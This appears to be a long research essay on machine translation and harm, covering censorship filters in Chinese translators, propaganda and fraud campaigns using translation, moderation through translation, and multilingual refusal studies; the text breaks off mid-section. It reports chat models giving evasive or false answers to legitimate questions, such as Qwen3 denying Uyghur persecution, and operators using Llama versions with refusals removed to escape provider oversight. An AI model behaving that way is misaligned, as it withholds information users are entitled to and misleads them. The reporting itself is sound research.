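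Ruo and colleagues found 15 forms of President Xi Jinping's name that made Tencent's keyword filter withhold the entire translation, not just the sentence containing the name. They include the name in Chinese characters, the respectful 习主席 ("President Xi"), the nickname 习大大 ("Uncle Xi") and spellings such as "xijinping", "XIJINPING" and "jinpingxi". Because the filter can't distinguish praise from criticism, it would block a party newspaper's admiring report on a visit by 习主席 as well as an article attacking him. It would also block a long business document that quoted one line of a speech and gave his name.

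Alibaba's notice is obscure, but it shows that a company can filter text and still tell readers that something is missing. The other companies could do the same but have chosen not to. A censor has reason to prefer silence, because a notice would draw attention to the rule and help people find it.

Readers of printed books face a similar problem. *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* (Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr, 2023) reports that translated literature often loses passages before publication in China, usually without the knowledge of its readers or original authors. The paper proposes software to detect such cuts automatically. A similar program could compare an online translation with its source and flag missing sentences, but users would have to suspect a problem before running it.

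Filters can also report users. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes how the chat function of YY, a Chinese video network, sent any message containing a blacklisted keyword to a remote server, along with the IDs of the sender and receiver. An online translator already receives everything its users submit, so its operator could keep a similar record without visibly changing the service. Researchers can't tell from missing translations whether any company does this.

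### iFlytek's app in 2018

The Chinese company iFlytek, known for its speech recognition, was removing political words from translations several years earlier. The South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app* described tests of the app in 2018, after the software engineer Jane Manchun Wong tweeted about the omissions.

When a tester said "Taiwan independence" in English, the Android app returned only the Chinese for "Taiwan". "Tiananmen massacre" produced only 大 ("big"), the first character of 大屠杀 ("massacre"), so the filter had probably removed everything else. Typing "Taiwanese independence" in Chinese produced an asterisk. The app also dropped "Winnie" from "Winnie and Friends", presumably because people in China had used pictures of Winnie-the-Pooh to mock Xi.

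Removing single words can change the meaning of a sentence, even one that supports the government position the filter is meant to protect. If the app dropped "independence" from "I oppose Taiwan independence", the reader would see "I oppose Taiwan", which insults the island.

The iPhone version translated the three terms that the newspaper checked, which suggests that iFlytek's engine could translate them and that a separate filter removed them on Android. Baidu's app also translated politically sensitive terms correctly in 2018. Baidu was filtering by 2024, so it probably introduced its rules, or at least extended them, between those years.

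A person close to iFlytek told the newspaper that no regulation required translation services to block political phrases. The company considered blocking them necessary because prominent events in China used its technology. Earlier that year, foreign guests at the Boao Forum, an international conference, had received as many as 500 of its translation devices.

The company may not have been free to choose, even without a specific regulation. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* defines censorship by companies as a response to a government demand, formal or informal, that is backed by a threat of real consequences. A company that has to guess what officials want has good reason to block too much.

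### Microsoft's part

Microsoft also filters in China, by some measures more heavily than its Chinese competitors. Chiu (2024) reported this in *Microsoft Bing’s censorship in China is even “more extreme” than Chinese companies’* for the news site Rest of World, citing the Citizen Lab research. Experts told Chiu that Chinese companies have reasons to censor less severely.

This seems to conflict with the finding that Bing censors less when translating into Chinese, but the comparison depends on what is measured. Bing's filter checks only one side of the translation, yet a single mention of Xi in Chinese can cause it to block the whole text. The number of rules is also a poor measure of how much text they block. In its study of search engines, Citizen Lab found that Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results.

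In 2023, Microsoft told Fox News that it was looking into that search study's conclusion, had "not yet been able to fully analyze the findings" and was contacting the lab for more information. The statement doesn't explain the translation filter. A year later, Chiu reported that Microsoft had maintained its heavy censorship in China despite growing scrutiny from American lawmakers.

Filters made for one country can affect users elsewhere. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) found that Bing disproportionately withheld search suggestions for names that are politically sensitive in China, even from users in the United States. The same gaps appeared in Windows' built-in search and in the search engine DuckDuckGo, which used Bing's suggestions. Bing also overreached in a more ordinary way, withholding suggestions for Dick Cheney and other people named Dick.

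The study examined search suggestions, so it isn't evidence that Microsoft's translator filters political text outside China. But a translation API could spread a filter in the same way. An online shop that bought its translations from a filtering service would pass the omissions on to its customers, perhaps without knowing.

### Chinese language models

A keyword filter leaves a gap that someone can find by comparing the translation with the source, but a language model could change political text without leaving a gap, for example by translating "massacre" as "incident".

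In exploratory tests for *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, Ahmed and Knockel (2024) asked language models about sensitive subjects in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The answers largely followed Chinese information controls when the question was in Simplified Chinese, but not when it was in Traditional Chinese, probably because much of the Simplified Chinese text available for training has already passed through censorship. Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, used a purpose-built censorship detector and warned that models trained on censored text are more likely to produce output that agrees with the state.

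Such a bias can change less in a translation, because the source text determines most of the content. It could still influence the choice between a neutral word and a loaded one, as the study of Hebrew and English political terms found for ChatGPT-4.

Alibaba's Qwen3 readily translated Chu and colleagues' harmful texts, but this doesn't show whether it would censor political ones. None of their categories was political, and the prompt asked for Traditional Chinese, in which Ahmed and Knockel saw less sign of censorship. The comparison does show that one company can block political terms in its translation service while its language model translates hate speech.

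Someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately avoids the company's keyword filter but not whatever the model learned from censored text. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built competitive models for the global market despite censorship. Any bias in those models' translations could therefore reach readers outside China.

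### Why weapons instructions are a harder target

Companies can filter translation on a large scale, as the Chinese services do, but it is unclear from their example how well such a filter would work against weapons instructions. Even for politics, a count of rules doesn't measure how much forbidden text still gets through.

Political censors often want to suppress whole topics, which distinctive names identify well. Blocking a tourist's question about the opening hours of Tiananmen Square matters little to the censor. A filter for weapons instructions would have to separate working instructions from news reports, military history, court evidence and safety guidance that use the same vocabulary. The instructions themselves may consist mostly of ordinary words for measuring, mixing and heating. A keyword list would therefore block many legitimate texts and still miss some dangerous ones.

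Keyword filters can overreach into subjects far from current politics. ChinaAid (2024), a Christian advocacy group, reports that a user in China who tried to translate material about Martin Luther, the 16th-century religious reformer, received a warning that translations must adhere to "core socialist values". This is a single anecdote, though the user was at least told about the restriction.

A classifier that considers the whole passage could do better than a keyword list. Youdao's apparent classifier is a poor precedent because it was built for political censorship and reacted to nonsense. A classifier trained on real manuals and harmless technical documents might make fewer mistakes, but its developers would have to test it in every language the service handles. They would also have to consider people who disguise a text or switch to another translator. Users in China have less opportunity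 to switch, since all five services that Ruo and colleagues tested filter political text.

Omitting text without telling the reader would be especially dangerous in technical documents. For example, a filter might delete a safety sheet's warning that a chemical can explode.

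## Translation in propaganda and fraud campaigns

The filters in China block political text that most other translation services would translate. Outside China, propagandists and fraudsters benefit from the lack of such filters. The best-documented example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes Russian state news and pro-Russian posts in dozens of languages.

### How the Pravda network produces its pages

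VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, exposed a network of websites in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites with shared infrastructure, most of them for readers in Russia and Ukraine. Five newer sites, which began publishing in the summer of 2023, were for readers of French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. In a second part of the report, VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, a web development company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

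The sites only republish posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, reports from Russian news agencies and announcements from official websites. Between 23 June and 19 September 2023, the five newer sites published 152,464 articles, or about 340 per site per day.

VIGINUM inferred from mistakes in the text that software had translated the news agency reports. One French article, copied from the Russian agency TASS, was about a Middle East trip by Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister. It called her "The Column" in places and used the masculine form of "the minister". In Russian, her surname is spelled the same as the word for a column, and the word for "minister" is masculine. A human translator would almost certainly have recognised her name. On VK, a Russian social media site, some of the network's videos for French and German audiences still had Cyrillic titles. VIGINUM did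 not identify the translation software.

The Government of Slovenia's *The network of fake Pravda sites* (2025) also infers machine translation from awkward language and many grammatical errors. But some articles needed no translation. The French site took much of its material from French-language Telegram channels. According to Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* (2025), the Georgian site relies mainly on Kremlin-affiliated sources that already publish in Georgian. The network has therefore published more articles than it has translated, possibly many more.

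A content filter would be unlikely to block most of this text. A TASS report on a minister's trip contains no slurs, threats or dangerous instructions, and even a false claim about the war looks like ordinary news. A provider would be more likely to notice the volume, since few customers translate hundreds of Russian news reports a day.

### From five languages to more than eighty

A few weeks after VIGINUM's report exposed the network, it had grown considerably, according to the European Digital Media Observatory's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024). *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of an American think tank, lists later editions in Catalan, Galician, Basque and Welsh, and others for Maori speakers in New Zealand and for countries across Africa and Asia.

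DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the network was automatically translating material into more than eighty languages and publishing it on more than 150 websites. Some of those sites probably need no translation, since about 40 of the 150 sites known a year earlier were in Russian, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

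Automatic translation makes such growth easy. The operators can open a Basque edition without anyone who writes Basque, using little more than a web address and a copy of the existing site. They had automated site setup years before, and once registered 30 sites in a few minutes.

DFRLab followed one story through the network. On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda websites and nine Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had told Belgium's prime minister by telephone that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". They cited an article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never happened. The story appeared in eleven languages, mostly French and English.

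In September 2026 DFRLab reported that a fabricated claim about Europe's role in a Russian ban on Armenian tomatoes had reached 18 languages in 29 hours. Machine translation would make that speed easy to achieve, but speed alone doesn't prove that the spreaders used it, because people who already post in each language could have picked up the claim.

Translation also helps Russian state media get around European Union sanctions. DFRLab found that some social media channels translate reports from banned outlets without crediting them, which hides the origin of the text. The Pravda websites are more open about their sources. VIGINUM found that the French site listed the source at the bottom of every article. Translation mainly helps these articles reach more readers.

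### Readers, search engines and chatbots

The network seems to have far fewer readers than its number of languages suggests. In November 2023 the five newer sites received about 154,000 visits, ranging from 10,700 for the French site to 55,000 for the Spanish one. If they were still publishing at their summer rate, they received about three visits per new article. The French site's Telegram channel had 119 subscribers.

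Later figures are lower still. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* cites an average of 955 unique visitors a month for the English site. That average isn't directly comparable with the 36,700 visits that VIGINUM reported for the same address, because one person can make many visits. The network has also put many editions on a newer address, news-pravda.com, so some readers may have moved there.

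The network has tried to look more popular than it is. From October 2023, 304 automated accounts on X shared six of its French, English and German articles. These shares raised the articles' share counts but don't show that the articles persuaded anyone.

People may also come across the material through search engines. VIGINUM found that the French site ranked first on Google for one narrow query about a Palestinian trade union leader, but was not among the first results for general searches such as "Russia War". Such a site might rank more easily in a language with few competing pages, which would give the smaller editions some value.

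DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link shows that an editor cited the network, but not how many readers followed the link or believed what they found.

Chatbots can also spread the Pravda network's claims. Euromaidan Press describes a test in which four of ten chatbots repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump and cited Pravda articles as evidence. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers use to train language models, along with signs that models had learned some of their content.

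DFRLab considers the network almost certainly intended to influence language models. This would explain otherwise odd choices such as a Welsh edition. Nearly all Welsh speakers can read English, so the edition adds few human readers, but it adds text in a language where a model has relatively little to learn from. A simpler explanation is that automation makes new editions so cheap that the operators don't need a good reason to add one.

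None of this evidence measures whether the translated articles persuaded readers. To measure that, researchers would have to compare readers' beliefs with those of similar people who had not read the articles.

### Why translated propaganda doesn't stand out

Awkward phrasing helped VIGINUM recognise translations, but it is a poor sign of propaganda because so much of the web is machine translated. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied 6.4 billion sentences from Common Crawl in 90 languages. They grouped each sentence with its translations and counted the languages in each group.

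Of the sentences in these groups, 57.1% were in a group with at least three languages. This is not the share of the web that machines translated, because the researchers included only sentences with at least one translation and counted originals as well as translations. In the whole archive, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation.

Thompson and colleagues found that translation quality fell as the number of languages rose, and inferred that machines had produced most of the larger groups of translations. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Translated sentences in languages with little text online tended to belong to larger groups. In the ten languages with the least data, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten languages with the most.

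The researchers looked up a sample of short English sentences that existed in at least eight languages and found that most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers had the articles translated to earn advertising revenue.

Stilted wording doesn't show that a news page in Basque or Welsh is propaganda, because many harmless pages are also machine-translated. If one machine-translated page in 1,000 were propaganda, a filter that blocked them all would block 999 harmless pages for each page of propaganda. VIGINUM instead linked the Pravda sites through their shared server addresses, page code and icon.

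Thompson and colleagues' data end in February 2020, so the proportions may be quite different today. Translation has also improved since then, so mistakes such as "The Column" are probably rarer.

### Campaigns that OpenAI has disclosed

Outside investigators see only what a campaign publishes, but OpenAI can also see what its users asked ChatGPT to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute in Israel. Its website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to a false author.

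ChatGPT did not write the articles on the website, but OpenAI found signs that a Slavic speaker had drafted some of them and then used machine translation. One article about Germany refers to the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call the alliance of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. A person with patchy English could have left the word in, but OpenAI considers machine translation more likely.

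The operators did use ChatGPT for social media posts. They wrote their requests in Russian, mostly asked for posts in English and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. This is the clearest case here of someone using a language tool to conceal a text's origin. The concealment seems to have worked for individual posts, but the website they advertised still contained the Russian word *svetofor*.

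The institute's posts typically received few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign near the bottom of level three on the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence campaign spreads.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a campaign in Argentina to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest there. Its members used ChatGPT to translate articles about the case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. They got translations into real news outlets and posted some of the articles on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. In at least one case they removed the long dashes from ChatGPT's text, apparently to make it look human-written.

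The Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but a few of the translated articles appeared on Argentinian news websites. OpenAI therefore rated this campaign at the low end of level four. Translation probably mattered, since a regional Argentinian outlet would have had little use for an article in Russian. The users also had ChatGPT translate instructions for a colleague in Pakistan, including how many posts to publish each day.

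Well-written posts in the right language can still reach few people. In another case in the February report, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven English posts at once. OpenAI found six of them on X. One had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another had 57 views on an account with 827. The difference in followers probably explains most of the difference in views.

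### When translation becomes part of writing

Some campaigns no longer have a separate translation step. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked in Chinese for posts in other languages. One group wanted English comments that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. Another wanted posts in English, Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese. Most of the posts received little or no reaction.

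OpenAI's rule on translating text that users supply doesn't cover requests for a new post. The model has to write the post itself, so the stricter rules on writing apply. In one case, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

Translation and rewriting also merge in CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites that spreads material for Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites. One article began with a language model's checklist of ten instructions, evidently left in by mistake. The second is "Rewrite in French", and others tell the model to condemn President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, speak positively about Putin and avoid mentioning other media.

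A model following this list rewrites the source instead of translating it faithfully. The operators may start with an ordinary news report, and the model adds the propaganda as it rewrites. A translation engine couldn't replace the model, because it would only reproduce the report in French. Refusing to translate harmful text wouldn't prevent this use, since the source may contain nothing harmful.

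The study doesn't show how many of the articles began in another language. Icard and colleagues found fragments of English, including "But may be que", in 42 of them. These articles may have been translated from English, but language models trained on large amounts of English also sometimes use it when writing French. The count is approximate because another language model searched for the fragments and nobody checked its results against human labels.

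Insikt Group, the research team at the security firm Recorded Future, had attributed the articles to versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the operators ran on their own computers. Two of the three most likely versions had been modified by their developers to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. Icard and colleagues tested the attribution by having seven models rewrite the articles, on the theory that a model changes less in text that resembles its own. The results were consistent with Llama 3 but also pointed to models from the French company Mistral. If the operators run the models themselves, no provider sees their requests or can close their account.

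### Fraud and extremist material

Translation can matter more than writing in fraud. The February report describes a case OpenAI named "False Witness", in which a group, probably in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to scams. The fraudsters posed as American law firms and the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. They offered to recover the lost money, then demanded deposits or a 15% "service fee".

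The group used ChatGPT for advertisements and forged documents, but most often to translate messages to and from victims. The fraudsters sometimes also asked for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Some victims appear to have lost thousands of dollars, based on the fraudsters' own messages, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

Translation in both directions lets a scammer with little English hold a long conversation with an American victim. OpenAI's argument about access is weak here, because the two may be unable to read each other's messages without translation. Most of the messages would also look harmless individually, such as "Please send a screenshot of the payment," which could come from any business.

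Closing the account would deprive the group of polished legal English, but a dedicated translation engine could still handle the basic conversation.

A second group, which ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, also needed translation among its own staff. It used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. With translation, such a gang can recruit people who share no language with their managers.

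The evidence on extremist propaganda is much weaker. None of OpenAI's three reports from 2026 describes a terrorist group using translation. The closest case is the French article that began with the leaked checklist. It repeats antisemitic conspiracy claims about Jeffrey Epstein and Israeli intelligence while purporting to reject them. Operators instructed the model to rewrite the source in French, but it removed a reference to *Le Point*, a French magazine, so the source may already have been in French. The article is evidence that operators used a language model to rework extremist claims, but not that they translated them.

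### Who reports misuse

Most of the detailed evidence about translation software in propaganda and fraud campaigns comes from OpenAI, which investigates misuse of ChatGPT and publishes some of what it finds. Companies that sell dedicated translation software seldom publish anything similar, so outsiders can learn less about campaigns that use it.

| Campaign | Evidence of translation | Software |
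|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Mistakes in the published articles | Unknown |
| International Burke Institute's website | The phrase "Svetofor coalition" | Unknown |
| Campaign for Rudnev in Argentina | Users' requests to ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| "False Witness" fraud | Users' requests to ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| CopyCop's French sites | Leaked instruction to rewrite in French | Probably models run by the operators |

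The largest operation in this table, the Pravda network, uses a translator that nobody has publicly identified, so the table is not evidence that criminals and propagandists prefer ChatGPT. The translator could be a commercial translation API, a free engine on the operators' own computers or a language model. An API provider might still hold millions of the network's sentences, or might have deleted them as soon as it returned the translations.

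OpenAI also sees only part of what these campaigns do. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that the people OpenAI investigates increasingly use several AI models. A campaign might write its posts with ChatGPT and translate them elsewhere. OpenAI would then see the writing but not the translation. The Burke Institute's operators apparently did something similar, using ChatGPT for the posts and another tool for the website.

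When no provider reports anything, investigators depend on translation mistakes such as "The Column" and *svetofor*. A campaign with fluent translations might escape notice or pass for the work of native speakers, so the known cases probably make propagandists' translations look worse than they are.

A lack of reports of misuse of a translation service could mean that nobody misuses it, that the company hasn't looked, or that the company found misuse and didn't disclose it. A company that looks for misuse and finds none could help researchers tell these possibilities apart by publishing that result and how it searched. Whether a company can search depends on how much of its customers' text it keeps.

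## Moderation and refusals when text changes language

A platform may have to translate a post to decide whether it breaks the rules, because its users write in far more languages than its reviewers can read. The reviewer then judges the translation, in which the software may have softened a threat or added an insult.

### Reviewers who can't read the post

To moderate a post that isn't in English, a platform can hire reviewers who read the language, run a classifier trained on it, or translate the post into English for review by a person or an English classifier. Translation is attractive because one set of reviewers and classifiers can serve every language the translator covers.

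*Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, describes how large American platforms review Tamil posts. More than 80 million people speak Tamil, mostly in India and Sri Lanka. Sometimes the platform translates a post automatically and doesn't tell the reviewer the original language, so the reviewer can't ask a Tamil-speaking colleague. At other times reviewers receive the original and have to use a translation tool themselves. One policy lead told CDT that the platform's built-in translators are known "not to work well in regional languages at all".

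Some platforms employ Tamil speakers but don't reserve Tamil posts for them. A post from South Asia might go to a reviewer in Europe, the Middle East or Africa. One company's policy team defended this practice as a way to apply the rules consistently everywhere.

Reviewers are scarce even in major languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses staffing data that European Union law requires platforms to publish. The Media Leader reports from the study that X has 9% as many moderators per post in Portuguese as in English, and 7% as many in Arabic and Spanish. YouTube has proportionately more moderators for most of the languages it covers than for English. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that the moderators Twitter (now X) reported for late 2023 could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German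 and 1% in Spanish.

Translation software covers Spanish well, but it often struggles with the slang people use to insult each other. In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study based on interviews with AI experts, Kenyan researchers complained that Google Translate favours outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, over newer ones. New insults are likely to appear first in the newer forms.

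Moderation rules can also lose their meaning when translated. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) describes moderators who had to apply a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, an indigenous language group of the Andes. Some of the offensive terms it listed meant nothing to Quechua speakers. Elswah and colleagues found a more promising approach at JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that assigns moderators to posts in their native language, but they question whether a much larger company could do the same.

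### A test with four Facebook posts

A leaked document from 2022 showed that Facebook used Google Translate to put borderline posts into English for its reviewers. Lien and Vishwanath, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (2025), took four Mandarin posts from that document, along with the English translations Facebook had used. They showed the translations to people in the United States and the originals to native Mandarin speakers in Taiwan. Both groups judged whether each post violated rules against hate speech, violent content, nudity or sexual solicitation.

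The survey also contained five harmless posts, such as a birthday greeting. Lien and Vishwanath excluded anyone who labeled two or more of them as violations, which left 175 of 274 American respondents and 88 of 100 Taiwanese respondents.

| Meaning, according to Lien and Vishwanath | Google's English | Who objected more often |
|---|---|---|
| "You go die" | "Monkey" | Taiwanese respondents |
| "Devious woman" | "Thief" | Taiwanese respondents |
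| "Zhentou, they are hooligans when taking clothes off!" | "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | Taiwanese respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| "Dead Chung's fans" | "Die loyal fans" | American respondents |

The first post seems to use characters for their sound, but Google translated the first character literally as "monkey". The last post shows the opposite error. Its first two characters are also the usual Taiwanese expression for "die-hard", so many Taiwanese respondents may have read it as a harmless remark about devoted fans, while the English looks like a death wish.

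Across all the posts, the Taiwanese respondents were significantly more likely than the Americans to judge a post a violation (z = −4.42, p < 0.001). This combined figure understates the problem because the error on the last post partly cancels the others. A platform that relied on translation could therefore remove the wrong posts even if it removed about the right number.

Four short posts are too few to show how often translation changes a decision, especially if they were chosen to illustrate bad translations. The respondents also had no training as reviewers and saw each post without its context.

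The comparison has a more basic weakness, because the two groups differed in nationality as well as in what they read. Even with an accurate translation, Americans might have tolerated "You go die" more than Taiwanese people did. Lien and Vishwanath had accurate translations, which one of them had written, but didn't show them to anyone. Showing them to a second group of Americans would have separated the effect of bad translation from that of culture. For "Monkey", at least, the translation is the obvious explanation, since nothing in the English suggests a wish for someone's death.

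Lien and Vishwanath recommend that Facebook survey randomly chosen users who read a post's language and take their answers into account. This would avoid the translation step, though the users would still need to know the platform's rules.

### How a softened threat stays online

Suppose someone posts the Spanish message about the bicycle, *Lárgate, idiota, o te rompo la bici*, under a neighbour's photograph. The platform forbids threats but allows mild insults.

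1. The neighbour reports the comment.
2. The platform's translator softens it to "Please go away, silly, or your bike might get damaged."
3. An English-speaking reviewer sees a childish insult and a vague warning, finds no threat and leaves the comment up.
4. The neighbour appeals. A second reviewer reads the same translation and reaches the same decision.

Both reviewers applied the rule correctly to the text they saw. The mistake is in the translation, which turns *te rompo* ("I'll smash your") into "might get damaged". This drops the speaker as the person who will do the damage, so the threat reads more like advice. Better training for reviewers wouldn't correct this, but showing them the original and naming its language would at least let them request a second translation.

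If 80% of threats remain recognisable after translation and reviewers catch 90% of those, the platform catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all threats. Perfect reviewers could raise this only to 80%.

A Tamil journalist told CDT that they had reported posts that said "I'm going to kill you" in Tamil, and that the platforms found no violation. When the journalist posted a screenshot of the abuse, a platform removed the screenshot. The interview doesn't establish whether a bad translation was responsible. A classifier could have missed the threat, or nobody may have looked at it. In the same project's survey, 69 of the 110 Tamil speakers who had reported a post were dissatisfied with the platform's response.

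### Translating before an automated check

Platforms receive too many posts for people to review, so classifiers make many moderation decisions. *Translate, then Detect*, presented at the Conference on Machine Translation in November 2025, tested whether classifiers detect toxic text better in the original language or in English translation. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used posts and comments in 17 languages that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The translation systems included Meta's NLLB, GPT-4o and two small open language models.

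The study measures success by AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for random guessing. The table gives the best result for each approach in eight of the languages.

| Language | Direct, off-the-shelf classifier | Direct, classifier trained on similar text | Translated into English first |
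|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | Not available | 0.85 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Thai | 0.57 | Not available | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | Not available | 0.89 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | Not available | 0.44 |

Translating text before classifying it worked better than the best off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of the 16 languages where the researchers could compare them. It did worse in Arabic and Hindi and no better in Hebrew. Compared with classifiers trained on similar text, it did better in only three of seven languages: Amharic, German and Turkish. A platform with enough labelled posts to train its own classifier therefore has less reason to translate.

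The count of 13 overstates how often translation helped. In Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, translation won with AUC scores below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. These four languages and Hindi, which also scored below 0.5, come from the same dataset, so something may be wrong with its labels or how the researchers used them. If the labels were reversed, some of these wins could become losses. In the other nine languages where translation won, it raised the AUC by 0.12 on average, a substantial gain.

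The comparison also favored translation because the researchers took the best result among all combinations of translator and English classifier, which gave the translated approach more chances to score well. When they used the same classifier for both approaches, translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages.

With the classifiers held constant, translating helped more when the translation scored higher on an automatic measure of quality and when the language had more text on the web. The relationship was stronger for NLLB than for the language models. Translating therefore tends to help least in low-resource languages, where a platform is least likely to have a good classifier of its own. The researchers warn that translating could widen the gap between languages.

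They also had a small Llama model judge toxicity. In low-resource languages, it usually did better with an English translation than with the original. An ordinary classifier given the translation did better still in six of seven languages. Replacing a classifier with a general language model is therefore not a reliable way to avoid translation, at least with a model of that size.

The datasets come from different websites and define toxicity differently, so the scores are a poor guide to which languages are hardest. The datasets also cover insults and hate speech in general, so the scores don't show how well translation preserves threats in particular.

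Meta is giving AI a larger role in moderation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced in March that its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. People will still decide the most serious cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* cites a Financial Times report that AI will replace more than 90% of the company's review staff for certain types of content.

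Meta reports better detection of scams and sexual solicitation but gives no accuracy figures by language, and it doesn't say whether the new systems translate posts first. Covering a language means only that the systems will process posts in it. Without figures for Tamil, its speakers can't tell whether the new systems would recognise the death threats that the journalist reported.

### Evasive replies in German and Zulu

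Chat models also treat the same message differently depending on its language. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues translated 1,118 sensitive questions and statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hate and other unsafe subjects into 13 languages. They sent these from 12 countries to 15 models and collected more than 700,000 replies.

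In hard moderation, the model refuses or returns nothing. In soft moderation, it replies but avoids the question, leaves out sensitive details, buries the answer in warnings, changes the subject or says something false.

The models refused outright 13.3% of the German prompts, the highest rate for any language, and about 9% of the Zulu ones. They gave soft replies, which only appeared to answer the prompt, to 14.3% of the German prompts and 24.9% of the Zulu ones.

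Evasive replies do not always prevent harm. Many of the prompts were legitimate questions, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and answering them vaguely makes nobody safer. Some soft replies were harmful themselves, as when Alibaba's Qwen3 was asked about the persecution of Uyghurs and replied that China had always respected religious freedom. A partial answer to a dangerous request can also count as soft moderation, even if it includes harmful content.

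Other replies in the same category were arguably the best available. When a prompt stated that gay people are a burden on society, a Gemini model replied that it strongly disagreed and that everyone deserves respect. Lipphardt and colleagues count this as soft moderation because the model didn't go along with the user. The models refused 8.52% of hate speech prompts and gave soft replies to 52.53%, many of which were probably similar objections.

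The rate for Zulu therefore includes sensible objections as well as misunderstandings, omissions and falsehoods. It also does not measure how many of the remaining replies were harmful. A model could evade more requests in one language and still give more harmful replies in that language.

Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models are overcautious in Zulu because they see little of it in training. Poor comprehension could produce the same pattern, because the researchers also counted irrelevant answers and requests for clarification as soft moderation. Bad translations of the prompts are a less likely cause, since native speakers checked the Zulu versions from Google Translate and the German ones from DeepL and made only minor corrections.

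The rates also depend on how the researchers detected soft moderation. Their own classifier flagged it in 53.92% of replies, while Gemini and ChatGPT, used as judges, flagged it in 15.72% and 16.68%. People who checked more than 12,000 classifications mostly agreed with the researchers' classifier. The figures for German and Zulu are therefore more useful for comparing the two languages than as absolute rates, and even that comparison assumes the detectors work equally well in both. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

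Users lose information whatever the cause. The median length of moderated replies was 398 characters, compared with 906 for the others.

### Training refusals in twelve languages

Chat models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. One likely reason is that developers do most of their safety training in English. In June 2026, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani) tested whether training in more languages helps.

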